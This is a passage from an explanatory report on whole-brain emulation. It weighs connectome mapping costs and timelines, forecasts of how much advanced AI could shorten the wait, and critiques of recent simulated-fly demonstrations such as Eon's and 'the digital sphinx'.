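The last row, proofreading, is the difficult one. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold speed-up applied to all of it, the work would still cost $83–250 million. The tool's speed implies a higher figure. Schons says it can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If that is the rate for one person using the tool, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. That is far less than 100,000 person-years, but at the cost per person-year implied by the 2023 estimate, it would still cost roughly $260–780 million.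 With today's published methods, a few hundred million dollars is therefore a more believable price than $100 million, which would require proofreading to become almost free.

Storage could also exceed the budget. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times the price of the whole map. Researchers would have to compress the images as they came off the microscopes, so nobody could check a doubtful connection against the originals.

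The five-year schedule is also ambitious. E11 Bio planned to increase both the imaged volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold each year. A whole mouse brain is 50,000 times larger than the starting volume of 0.01 cubic millimetres, so reaching it would take nearly five such steps, which is presumably where the five years came from. On that plan, the organisation would be handling about a cubic millimetre by the end of 2026. The first milestone, a preprint that Payne promised for early 2025, did not appear until the end of September. Schons, writing more than a year after Payne, still put the mouse map about five years away.

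The main American public programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, has a slower timetable. The National Institutes of Health launched it in 2023. According to Schons, it aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. A thirtieth is about 17 cubic millimetres, roughly 17 times the largest piece densely mapped so far. The complete map would therefore come after 2033, which fits Wellcome's 10 to 15 years better than E11 Bio's five. If it arrived in the mid-2030s, modellers would have only a few years to produce a mouse emulation within the decade that Schons names.

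### From $1,000 a neuron to 25 cents

The cost of mapping each neuron in a connectome has halved roughly every five years, on average, over about 38 years. It was an estimated $16,500 for the worm connectome of 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at roughly $100 for recent larval zebrafish projects, a 165-fold fall.

For a human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, the price of mapping a neuron would have to fall much faster than it has. At 25 cents each, mapping 86 billion neurons would cost $21.5 billion, and that covers only the map. Mammalian neurons now cost about $1,000 each, so reaching 25 cents would take 12 halvings. To get there by the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date, the price would have to halve slightly faster than every two years, which is more than twice the historical rate. At the historical rate, it would reach 25 cents in the 2080s, roughly the late end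 of Schons's error bars.

This table shows when each price would be reached, starting from $1,000 in 2026.

| Price per neuron | Cost of a human map | Halving every five years | Halving every two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.50 | about $215 billion | about 2069 | about 2043 |
| $0.25 | about $21.5 billion | about 2086 | about 2050 |
| $0.01 | about $0.9 billion | about 2109 | about 2059 |

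The table also shows roughly how much the date depends on money. A funder willing to pay ten times as much could start about 17 years earlier if costs fell at the old rate, and about seven years earlier at the faster rate. The bottom row is close to Schons's figure for a $1 billion human connectome.

The historical trend is a weak guide to mammals, however, because it comes entirely from small animals. The worm has only about 300 neurons, so the fixed costs of a 15-year project were high per neuron. Part of the later fall in cost per neuron came from spreading such costs over more neurons. Mammals also have much more tissue to image per neuron. The fly team imaged about 500 cubic microns for each neuron, while a mouse brain has roughly 7,000 per neuron and a human brain about 14,000. Proofreading time rises even more steeply, from half an hour for a fly neuron to 40 hours or more for a mouse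 neuron.

Cost per unit of tissue is a fairer comparison. At $100 a neuron, the male fly's nervous system comes to about $200 million per cubic millimetre. At $1,000 a neuron, proofreading alone for a mouse brain comes to about $140 million per cubic millimetre. These rough figures are similar even though the price per neuron differs tenfold. They suggest that the volume of tissue determines much of the cost, and that counting neurons makes large brains look cheaper than they are.

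Schons estimates that a first human map would cost around $100 billion, based on multiplying the mouse price by 1,000, roughly the ratio of neurons. But *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives the human brain about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Multiplying by that ratio instead raises the estimate to $240–720 billion, given a mouse price of $100–300 million.

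Even his own estimate of $100 billion for the map is hard to reconcile with his estimate of tens of billions for the whole emulation. He notes that the larger figure is based on today's prices for microscopes and storage, so the smaller one presumably allows for those prices to fall by the 2040s. At 2023 prices, imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would cost $480–720 billion. Even with the tenfold saving that Payne expects from light microscopes, imaging alone would cost $48–72 billion. Storing all the raw images at the price Payne quotes would cost more than $2 trillion, and proofreading at PATHFINDER's present speed would take about nine million person-years. A human map in the 2040s therefore requires large improvements in every stage, beyond those that researchers have already demonstrated in small samples.

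However, costs may not fall smoothly. A mouse map for $100 million would cost about $1.40 per neuron. The price would have to halve roughly every six months to fall that far from $1,000 in five years. A $21.5 billion human map would then take only about four more halvings, even allowing for the greater volume of tissue around each human neuron, and mapping a human brain by the late 2040s would look easy. If a mouse map still cost several billion dollars in the mid-2030s, that date would look very unlikely. The price of the first mouse connectome is probably the best early test of his forecast.

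### What a bigger budget could speed up

Some of the work gets faster almost in proportion to spending. Microscopes can image different parts of a brain at the same time, and proofreaders can work on different neurons. The 2023 plan for a mouse brain needed 20 microscopes for five years, or 100 microscope-years. At the same speed, a human brain would need about 240,000 microscope-years, which 24,000 microscopes could finish in ten years. That time depends on manufacturing and money, so a determined government could shorten it.

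Other steps have to happen in order. A funder would take a large risk by paying for a mouse emulation before anyone had a working fly or fish emulation, because nobody would know which measurements to collect. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly argue that validated emulations of small animals would help to guide and justify investment in emulating mammals. A disappointing result in small animals could delay the larger budgets by years, even if mapping had become cheap.

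Recording a whole mammalian brain is also not yet possible at any price, and Schons calls the alternative, inferring what neurons do from their structure and molecules, speculative and underexplored. He suggests a series of progressively larger studies to find out what data a mammalian emulation would need. These would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with tens of billions for a human emulation. His dates have the least evidence behind them for this part of the plan, because it depends on a discovery that nobody has made and there is no cost trend to project from.

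He considered whether AI could bring emulation sooner than he predicted. He expects it to speed up some steps a great deal, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work involves handling tissue, where chemistry and physics limit the speed, and it relies on skills that take years to learn. PATHFINDER is a partial counterexample because it addresses what was by far the largest cost in the 2023 estimate, but it doesn't speed up the fixing, slicing or imaging of tissue.

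## The view that advanced AI would shorten the wait to a year or so

Schons doubts that AI will bring human emulation forward by much. Others expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work people do, to arrive well before the late 2040s. AI could then take over the research, and the remaining wait would mostly be for cells to grow, chemicals to soak in and microscopes to finish imaging.

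In a 2026 memo on the online forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a user called djbinder writes that nobody is likely to emulate a human brain before AGI arrives. After that, emulation would take about six months at the very best, and could easily take more than a year. The memo is inconsistent on this point, because its summary says that emulation could come "several years after AGI, but probably not several months after".

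djbinder used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for both the calculations and the writing. The numbers are rough, but they are still useful because the memo sets out the steps behind them, so a reader can check each one. djbinder wants a more ambitious emulation than Schons's generic one: a copy of a particular person that can go on learning.

### Whether AGI would come first

djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and writes that experts don't expect human emulation without AGI before the mid-2040s. djbinder sees "essentially no overlap" between these dates, which is a little too strong because some AGI forecasts are just as late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews AGI forecasts for the research organisation RAND. Prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from computing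 power, put AGI in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. But in the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, about the same as Schons's optimistic date for emulation.

The survey is probably the weakest of these forecasts. Its respondents answered in 2023, and their median was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Forecasts from all the methods they reviewed have been moving earlier, so AGI looks likely to come before whole-brain emulation.

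Emulation could arrive before AGI if it received far more funding or if AI progress stalled. djbinder accepts that emulation would arrive much sooner if governments or companies spent as much on it as they now spend on AI, hundreds of billions of dollars, but doubts that anyone will do this before AGI. Carboncopies, which promotes emulation research, describes a scenario in which AI systems that do research cost more to run than human researchers cost to hire, and further progress has to wait for insights from the brain. Recent forecasts make a long stall look less likely, though they don't rule it out.

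The question also depends partly on how AGI is defined. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a faithful human emulation would itself be AGI, in a sense. The timing depends on whether engineers first build AGI some other way, so that it can do the research on emulation.

### From neurons in a dish to a human brain

The memo's schedule assumes superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, rather than just AGI as defined above. This superintelligence would design the experiments, write the modelling software and proofread the map at almost no cost. If it arrived a year or two after AGI, emulation would come that much later.

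Even a superintelligence would need data to learn the rules by which a neuron responds to its inputs and changes over time, a part of translation that djbinder calls "functionalization". Each measurement would record what happens when a neuron of a known type, in a known state, receives a given input for a given time. Technicians would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, fix them chemically and read out their molecules. Fixing a neuron kills it, so each one provides only one measurement.

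The delay comes from growing the neurons, which take one to three months to mature. With two batches, one to work out the rules and one to check them, this stage would take three to six months. If the AI needed three or four batches, the stage would take six to 12 months. Nobody knows how many measurements are necessary. The estimated cost is about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for 100 million. Simulating the molecules could replace some of the experiments, though today it would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. AI could probably make the simulations much cheaper, but researchers would still want at least one batch of real neurons to check them against.

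Researchers would next scan at least one mouse brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with that of real mice. They would do this before scanning a person because scanning destroys the brain. If they later found that they had failed to stain for an important molecule, they couldn't go back and stain for it. The author expects at least one or two rounds of correction at this stage, each taking weeks to months, and adds that a cautious team might also want to try monkeys.

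The human scan comes last. According to djbinder, preparing the tissue chemically takes several weeks on its own, whatever the budget.

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning the rules from grown neurons | 3 months | 12 months |
| Testing on a mouse | 2 months | 4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total, if no steps overlap | 7 months | 20 months |

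The shortest times add up to seven months, so even the six-month figure requires some steps to overlap. The author describes the steps as largely serial, which leaves little room for that. Testing a mouse emulation means little until the rules exist, and nobody should scan a person until the mouse emulation works.

### How many microscopes the scan needs

The memo gives three estimates for imaging a human brain, measured in microscope-years (one microscope running for a year). The last column shows how many microscopes would be needed to finish the imaging in three months.

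| Method | Microscope-years | Microscopes for a three-month scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electron microscopy | about 190,000 | 760,000 |
| Expansion microscopy as published | about 900,000 | 3.6 million |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | about 16,000 | 64,000 |

The electron microscopy figure contains a mistake. djbinder writes that 20 microscopes "took roughly four years" to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years, and multiplies by 2,400 because a human brain is that many times larger. But nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. The four-year figure looks like a version of Wellcome's 2023 projection, which Schons reports as about five years. That projection implies 240,000 microscope-years for a human brain.

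The 80 microscope-years also follow from the imaging speeds in the memo. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels 10 nanometres across, and a microscope that images 200 million voxels a second would need 79 years to cover them. But 200 million is the top of the memo's range. At the bottom, 100 million, a human brain would take about 380,000 microscope-years. Electron microscopy is therefore probably slower than the table suggests.

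The 900,000 figure has a firmer basis because it is extrapolated from a measured imaging speed. The LICONN team imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. At that rate, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

The third estimate matters most because the schedule depends on it. A newer microscope called ExA-SPIM illuminates and images a whole thin sheet of tissue at once. It collects voxels 56 times as fast as LICONN's microscope, but not yet at a fine enough resolution to trace every neuron. Dividing 900,000 by 56 gives about 16,000. Nobody has combined the faster optics with LICONN's tissue preparation, so 16,000 is a target engineers might reach, not a measurement. A superintelligence could plausibly solve this kind of optics problem, but it would still have to build and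 test the instrument.

A one-year scan would need 16,000 of these microscopes, which would cost $3–4 billion at $175,000 to $250,000 each. A three-month scan would need 64,000, for $11–16 billion. These figures, which cover only the microscopes, are much lower than the $48–72 billion that imaging a human brain would cost with the savings Payne expects. djbinder estimates that a one-year scan would also need 1,000 to 2,000 workers, or equivalent robots, to process the tissue.

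Imaging would take several times longer if the tissue had to be stained repeatedly. Each imaging pass shows four to six kinds of protein, and technicians can reach about 20 by washing and restaining the tissue between passes. Imaging 20 proteins would take four or five passes, or 64,000 to 80,000 microscope-years. Repeated staining may well be necessary if, as most of the surveyed neuroscientists thought, recovering some memories requires locating individual biomolecules.

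The memo's other errors are harmless. For example, a table in its appendix gives 6.5 hours as the time needed to image a cubic millimetre, although LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of that volume. The 16,000 figure doesn't depend on this, but the error is a reason to treat all these calculations as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Superintelligent AI might also find a different way to scan a brain. djbinder doubts it, but admits to not having looked into it very hard. A scan would have to capture details about 15 nanometres across throughout 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. MRI is far too coarse to show them in a living brain, and light scatters within about a millimetre of the surface. X-rays can image fixed tissue without slicing it, but researchers have done this only on samples tens of microns wide, and at present speeds a human brain would take millions of years. Another method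 uses viruses to give neurons DNA barcodes, then sequences the barcodes to work out the wiring. It would require infecting every neuron in a living brain, and it wouldn't record where the synapses are or what they contain.

### Why faster thinking runs into a floor

AI shortens the time researchers spend thinking, which here includes designing experiments, writing software and analysing data. It has much less effect on how long a neuron takes to mature. If P is the physical time a project needs, C is the thinking time and s is how many times faster AI does the thinking, the total time is

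T = P + C/s

T can't fall below P, however large s becomes. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when they speed up only part of it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that emulation needs 20 years of thinking at the pace of human researchers, plus one year of physical work whose steps must be done one after another.

| Speed-up of the thinking | Total time |
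| --- | --- |
| None | 21 years |
| 2 times | 11 years |
| 10 times | 3 years |
| 100 times | about 14 months |
| Unlimited | 1 year |

An estimate of "a year or so" therefore holds only if the physical work fits into about a year and AI does the thinking roughly 100 times faster than people. A tenfold speed-up would still leave a wait of three years. If the physical work took five years, faster thinking could not bring the total below five.

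Some of the physical time can still be cut. Imaging time is the number of microscope-years needed divided by the number of microscopes, so a larger budget to buy more microscopes shortens it. AI can also choose experiments better, so fewer fail.

### What AI has done for laboratories so far

The best evidence on how AI affects research is about today's systems. It shows which parts of research AI speeds up and which it doesn't, but it can't show how fast a superintelligence would think.

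In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, a speed-up of about 1.2 times in a 40-hour week. They also found that as AI made some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moved to physical experiments and to checking results. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists were recruited through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. All of these figures are self-reported, which makes them weaker evidence than measurements of how fast the scientists' projects moved.

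Usage records show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the findings, reports that gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only about 12% of sessions. Researchers hardly used Claude for most physical tasks. Computational neuroscience was among the fields with heavy use, while laboratory chemistry had less use than its number of researchers would suggest. Emulation needs both computational and laboratory work, so today's AI probably helps modellers much more than the people who handle tissue.

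Anthropic's economists also modelled how far AI could raise scientific output. In statistics and computer science, which need few experiments, current AI would roughly double output, and automating every non-physical step would multiply it by at most 15 to 16. They present these as scenarios, not forecasts. Research with mice and brain tissue depends more on physical work, so its ceiling is presumably much lower unless that work speeds up too.

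Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes software that lets AI agents run microscopes, robotic arms and liquid-handling machines, several at a time and around the clock. Anthropic began developing it with the Janelia Research Campus, which also works on mapping the zebrafish brain. The company says the software cuts the time needed to connect a laboratory's instruments from the usual weeks or months to hours or minutes. So some of the delay that seems to come from physical processes is human labour, which AI can remove, though gels will still take as long to set and neurons as long to mature.

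AI can also reduce the number of experiments that fail. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. The task has typically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, so finding the good ones still required laboratory tests. Both examples come from a company describing its own products, and neither involves work with whole animals, which the mouse stage of the schedule depends on. James Zou, who builds automated laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments robots can do so far are mostly in chemistry, and that working with animals is much harder.

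Emulation is also unusually short of experimental data, which is what AI is worst at supplying. The summary sheet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a lack of such data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

Few people have published estimates of how much AI would speed up biology as a whole. The best known comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes this estimate alongside similar ones from other AI leaders and describes the group's own view as "cautiously ambivalent". Amodei's tenfold speed-up would cut Schons's optimistic wait of about 22 years to a little over two, and the neuroscientists' median wait of 99 years to about ten, both counted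 from when AI became capable enough. Emulation would then come sooner than Schons expects but later than the memo's most hopeful schedule.

### Failures, and what money can do about them

Schons is doubtful about AI partly because any of the dozens of steps can fail. If a project has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of working the first time, the chance that all of them do is only 12%. The memo's six-month schedule assumes that everything succeeds on the first try, and its author admits that a lot could go wrong. Schons adds that a model might turn out to need hundreds of molecular labels per neuron instead of a few. Twenty labels already take four or five passes, so hundreds could make the scan impractical with present staining methods.

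Researchers could partly overcome this objection by spending more. At the speed hoped for in the memo, imaging a mouse brain would take one microscope about seven years, so 80 microscopes could do it in a month. With 800 microscopes, costing up to $200 million, researchers could image ten mouse brains in a month, each prepared differently. This would avoid many of the delays Schons has in mind, particularly those caused by choosing the wrong stain or damaging the tissue.

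Advanced AI would help less with faults that take a long time to appear. A mouse emulation might behave normally for an hour and then drift over several weeks as small errors in its learning rules accumulated. Researchers would have to run it for weeks to detect this, and longer to check whether its memories lasted. djbinder considers long-term behaviour particularly hard to validate.

Supply is another difficulty. Manufacturers now make a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year, by the memo's estimate, and a three-month human scan would need 64,000. The author expects factories to build them during the earlier experiments, and thinks the instruments are simple enough for this. But then someone would have to order tens of thousands of microscopes before the mouse tests had shown which design was right. Waiting for the results would be safer, but would delay the human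 scan by the time needed to build the microscopes.

With less luck, researchers might need four batches of neurons at three months each, then five two-month rounds with mice. They might then scan a human brain over a year with 16,000 microscopes, find a fault and spend another year scanning a second brain. That would take 46 months, or nearly four years. A wait of several years after superintelligence therefore seems more believable than a wait of one, which fits the memo's summary better than its schedule. Even so, if superintelligence arrived in 2035, human emulation would follow in about 2039, well before Schons's optimistic date. The case for a much shorter wait still holds if the work takes more than a year, but it depends on AI being able to learn the rules from neurons in dishes and tests on animals, which nobody has shown to be possible.

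If the memo is right, spending on emulation today has little effect on when it arrives. djbinder guesses that everything the field achieves before AGI would save only half a month if AGI is three years away, and three months if it is 20 years away, because AI would quickly redo most of the work. These estimates may be too low. The $100 million programme that Schons proposes for flies and fish would show which measurements a faithful model needs. An AI that started with those results might avoid several two-month rounds with mice, or a human scan that recorded the wrong molecules.

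## The view that a working model could come before the map is finished

Schons and djbinder both expect researchers to map a human brain before anyone emulates one. The minimal criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues make that order necessary, because they require an emulation to have an accurate connectome. A simulation doesn't require one, so a simulation that behaved like a person might arrive long before the map if someone could build it from coarse scans, recordings or video. The cost of mapping would then be a poor guide to when it would arrive.

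### Guessing the wiring from a scan

Fudan University's 86-billion-neuron model got its wiring from MRI. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team scanned one of its members, Jianfeng Feng, and divided the images into 23,863 small blocks. The amount of grey matter in a block determined how many neurons it received. The team used diffusion MRI, which traces nerve fibres by how water moves along them, to set how likely neurons in one block were to connect to those in another. Inside each block, the neurons connected at random or, in the cortex, followed a standard template of layers.

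An average block of cortex holds about 830,000 neurons. The scan therefore constrains estimates of how heavily one group of neurons connects to another, but it doesn't show which individual neurons are connected.

The full model had 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. Lu and colleagues left out learning.

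The team set the strengths of the synapses using functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a rough sign of brain activity. They adjusted the model until its predicted signal followed the one from the real brain. At rest, the two signals reached a correlation of 0.93, which is less impressive than it looks because the team had tuned the model to those same signals.

A harder test used 30 trials in which one of the researchers rated how pleasant a picture was. The correlation averaged 0.53 across the brain and only 0.35 in the brainstem. A statistical formula predicted the ratings from the model's activity with a correlation of 0.575. But the model's input was a signal the team had derived from scans of the researcher's visual cortex during the same task, not the pictures themselves, so it may already have contained some of the information about the ratings.

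The fitting method is another reason for doubt. The team tuned the synapses on a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then generated the full-sized model from the same statistics. They report that the larger network gives highly consistent fMRI signals. If a network with 1/430 as many neurons fits the scans about as well, a good fit is little evidence that the fine wiring is right.

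More computing power wouldn't solve this. Researchers from the Allen Institute and elsewhere have simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, though nobody has mapped one. The simulation had 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang, who argues that a copy's faithfulness depends on how much of the living brain people can measure, not on how many neurons they simulate. Feng, also at Warwick, says there that current models reproduce "selected structural and functional features".

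### Learning from activity and behaviour

Another way to build a working model without a finished map is to record what neurons do and train a network to predict it. The best example is a model of mouse visual cortex that Andreas Tolias and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They trained it on recordings from several mice watching videos. It could then predict how neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of image it had not trained on, such as visual noise. It needed little extra training to work on a new mouse.

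The model's success on unfamiliar material is better evidence than a fit to its training data. But the model covers only the visual cortex, and predicting responses to what a mouse sees is far from predicting how it decides or remembers. The method also needs recordings of individual neurons, which nobody can yet make across a whole mammalian brain. Its predictions may drift quickly, as those for the worm did.

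Human behaviour is much easier to collect. Also in 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues further trained a large language model on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It describes how people choose in general. To imitate one person, it would need that person's record and, like the model trained on a diary, would have to invent whatever the record left out.

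One proposal would apply this approach to an animal's whole life. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford, where one group suggested "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads". They would record video and sound of a mouse throughout its life, then use machine learning to infer an artificial neural network that would have produced the same behaviour. When the mouse was two years old, they would compare its reactions to new tasks with the model's, then map its brain to check that the brain and the model worked alike.

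The group estimated that its plan would cost around $10 million, while Schons expects a mouse emulation to cost $1 billion. The budget can't cover the last step, because even the lowest estimate for a mouse connectome is ten times as much. Without that step, the group would have no way to tell an emulation from a good imitation. Participants at the meeting where the plan was discussed ranked it sixth of eight projects. Zanichelli, who later co-wrote the 2025 report on the field, doubted at the same meeting that either wiring maps or recordings from brain implants would be enough to reconstruct a human brain faithfully.

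### Eon's fly

A modeller can also use whatever part of the map exists and fill in the rest. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, released a video of a digital fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026).

Eon had a connectome of the fly's brain but not of its nerve cord, which turns commands from the brain into leg movements. In a technical post two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon Systems explained how it got around this.

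| Part of the fly | Where it came from |
| --- | --- |
| Brain wiring | A published connectome with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections |
| Response of each neuron | One simple formula for every neuron, in a brain model published in 2024 |
| Vision | A separate published model of 64 cell types, with little effect on behaviour |
| Link from brain to body | A few output neurons, which Eon's staff matched to movements by hand |
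| Walking movements | Software controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | A published model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan |

Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals between the brain and the body. If the virtual leg touches sugar, for example, the taste neurons in the brain model become active, and the activity spreads along the mapped connections. The software then checks a few descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain. One sets the walking speed and two control steering. A controller that can already walk turns these commands into leg movements. Eon Systems compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let a driver control the car without managing the engine.

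Eon lists many limitations of its model. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon uses only a few. Its staff chose some of the links between brain and body "somewhat arbitrarily", and the visual activity shown prominently in the video is "somewhat decorative". The model mostly lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Andregg adds that the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories. Eon also warns in its technical post against treating the simulated fly as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

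Andregg's announcement was less careful, crediting the fly with "91% behavior accuracy" without defining the term. A reporter at The Verge who had studied animal behaviour at university could not work out what the number meant. Andregg attributed it to four ingredients: the wiring, the number of synapses in each connection, whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and the simple neuron formula. The 2024 brain model, which had no body, used the same four, so the 91% probably describes how well that model's predictions matched experiments. Publicity about the fly also included a figure of 95%, which Futurism links to the same brain model. Neither number appears to measure how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one.

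Critics focused on how little the brain model had to do. The newsletter Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the whole connectome: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The makers of the body model had already released a similar video of it that used no connectome.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body's controllers can already balance and walk, so they turn almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, into something that looks like fly behaviour. The virtual world is also so simple that there may be only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is not doing a task.

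The harshest criticism came from Kenneth Hayworth, a fly researcher and the president of the Brain Preservation Foundation. He wrote on X that Eon's video was misleading and accused the company of trying to raise money from naive investors. He thinks the field mainly lacks a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that completing one could take years or decades. He expects uploading a human brain to take "many decades, perhaps centuries". Hayworth has long supported preserving brains for future uploading, so his criticism doesn't come from dislike of the goal.

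Andregg replied that there are different levels of uploading. Preserving Hope objects that by this definition, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. Philip Shiu, who led the work on that model and is now Eon's head of engineering, partly agrees with the critics. In The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

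Eon's next goal would test more directly whether a working model can come before a finished map. The company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That would be early 2028. Schons estimates that even the first mouse connectome is about five years away. Unless mapping speeds up enormously, Eon will either miss its date or have to make up most of the mouse's wiring.

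When the male fly connectome came out in September 2026, people posted more fly demonstrations, including videos of fly brains playing Doom and Minecraft and controlling a robot. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them and found that most did not include a full loop from sensing to moving. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained on a single track and could not play others.

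### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* that a model can move like a fly without any fly wiring. Their model connected a worm's brain to a fly's body and walked realistically.

The model works in a loop:

1. The virtual fly has 148 sensors that measure the position and movement of its legs and body. The software feeds their signals, in random combinations, into the worm's 82 sensory neurons.
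2. The signals spread through the worm's 302 neurons along their real connections. The researchers set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and did not adjust it afterwards.
3. An artificial neural network reads the activity of the worm's motor neurons and converts it into forces on the fly's six legs.

In the last step, the researchers trained only the artificial network. They used reinforcement learning, which improves a network by trial and error, and rewarded it for moving the legs the way real flies do. A worm has no legs, so its connectome cannot contain instructions for walking on six legs.

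Brunton and colleagues call the sphinx "scientifically meaningless" and built it as a warning. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's brain, but they did not test this. In August 2026 the journal eLife published the paper with its reviews, and one reviewer asked for that test. Another pointed out that worms move by rhythmic wriggling, so the worm's wiring might have helped produce the rhythm of walking. A third suspected that the method would be harder to apply to behaviour such as navigating by sight. The sphinx is therefore solid evidence about walking but weaker evidence about behaviour in general.

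It also differs from Eon's method. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to connect its model's parts, but the company's post describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly brains at Janelia, told the magazine that Eon had not published enough for anyone to know whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

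The sphinx shows that behaviour is weak evidence about the brain model when another part of the system could have produced that behaviour alone. One test is to replace the connectome with a random network and see what the simulated animal can no longer do. If nothing changes, the connectome was not contributing. Another is to compare the model's neurons with recordings from a living animal. The third reviewer asked how the researchers would have recognised a meaningless model if they had not made it meaningless on purpose. Nobody has a complete answer, and the question will be more pressing when someone presents a mouse emulation.

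In a narrow sense, the sphinx also supports the idea that behaviour can be reproduced before the map is finished. It produced realistic fly walking without using any mapped fly neurons. But it needed recordings of the exact behaviour it was meant to reproduce, and it learned only walking.

### A lifetime of behaviour fits on a memory stick

A person's behaviour contains far less information than the wiring of their brain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, think and act at only about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A fast typist, for example, writes two words a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, which gives

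2 words/s × 5 letters/word × 1 bit/letter = 10 bits/s.

Other activities have similar rates. Memory champions take in random digits at about 5 bits a second, and professional players of the video game StarCraft act at about 10. The highest estimates, for reading and recognising objects, are 30 to 50.

Someone who is awake 16 hours a day for 80 years has about 1.7 billion waking seconds. At 10 bits a second, everything that person ever does comes to 17 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister give just under 4 gigabytes for a century without sleep. Their figure covers what a person takes in rather than what the person does, but they find the two rates are about equal.

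They estimate that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and that storing the strength of each takes about 5 bits, and they round the total to 50 terabytes. That total leaves out which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a full list of connections would be roughly ten times larger.

| Item | Approximate size |
| --- | --- |
| Raw images of a human brain, scaled up from the 500 petabytes expected for a mouse | 1.2 million petabytes |
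| List of all connections and their strengths | 0.5 petabytes (500 terabytes) |
| Strengths of the synapses alone | 50 terabytes |
| Everything a person takes in over 100 years without sleep | under 4 gigabytes |
| Everything a person does in 80 years | 2 gigabytes |
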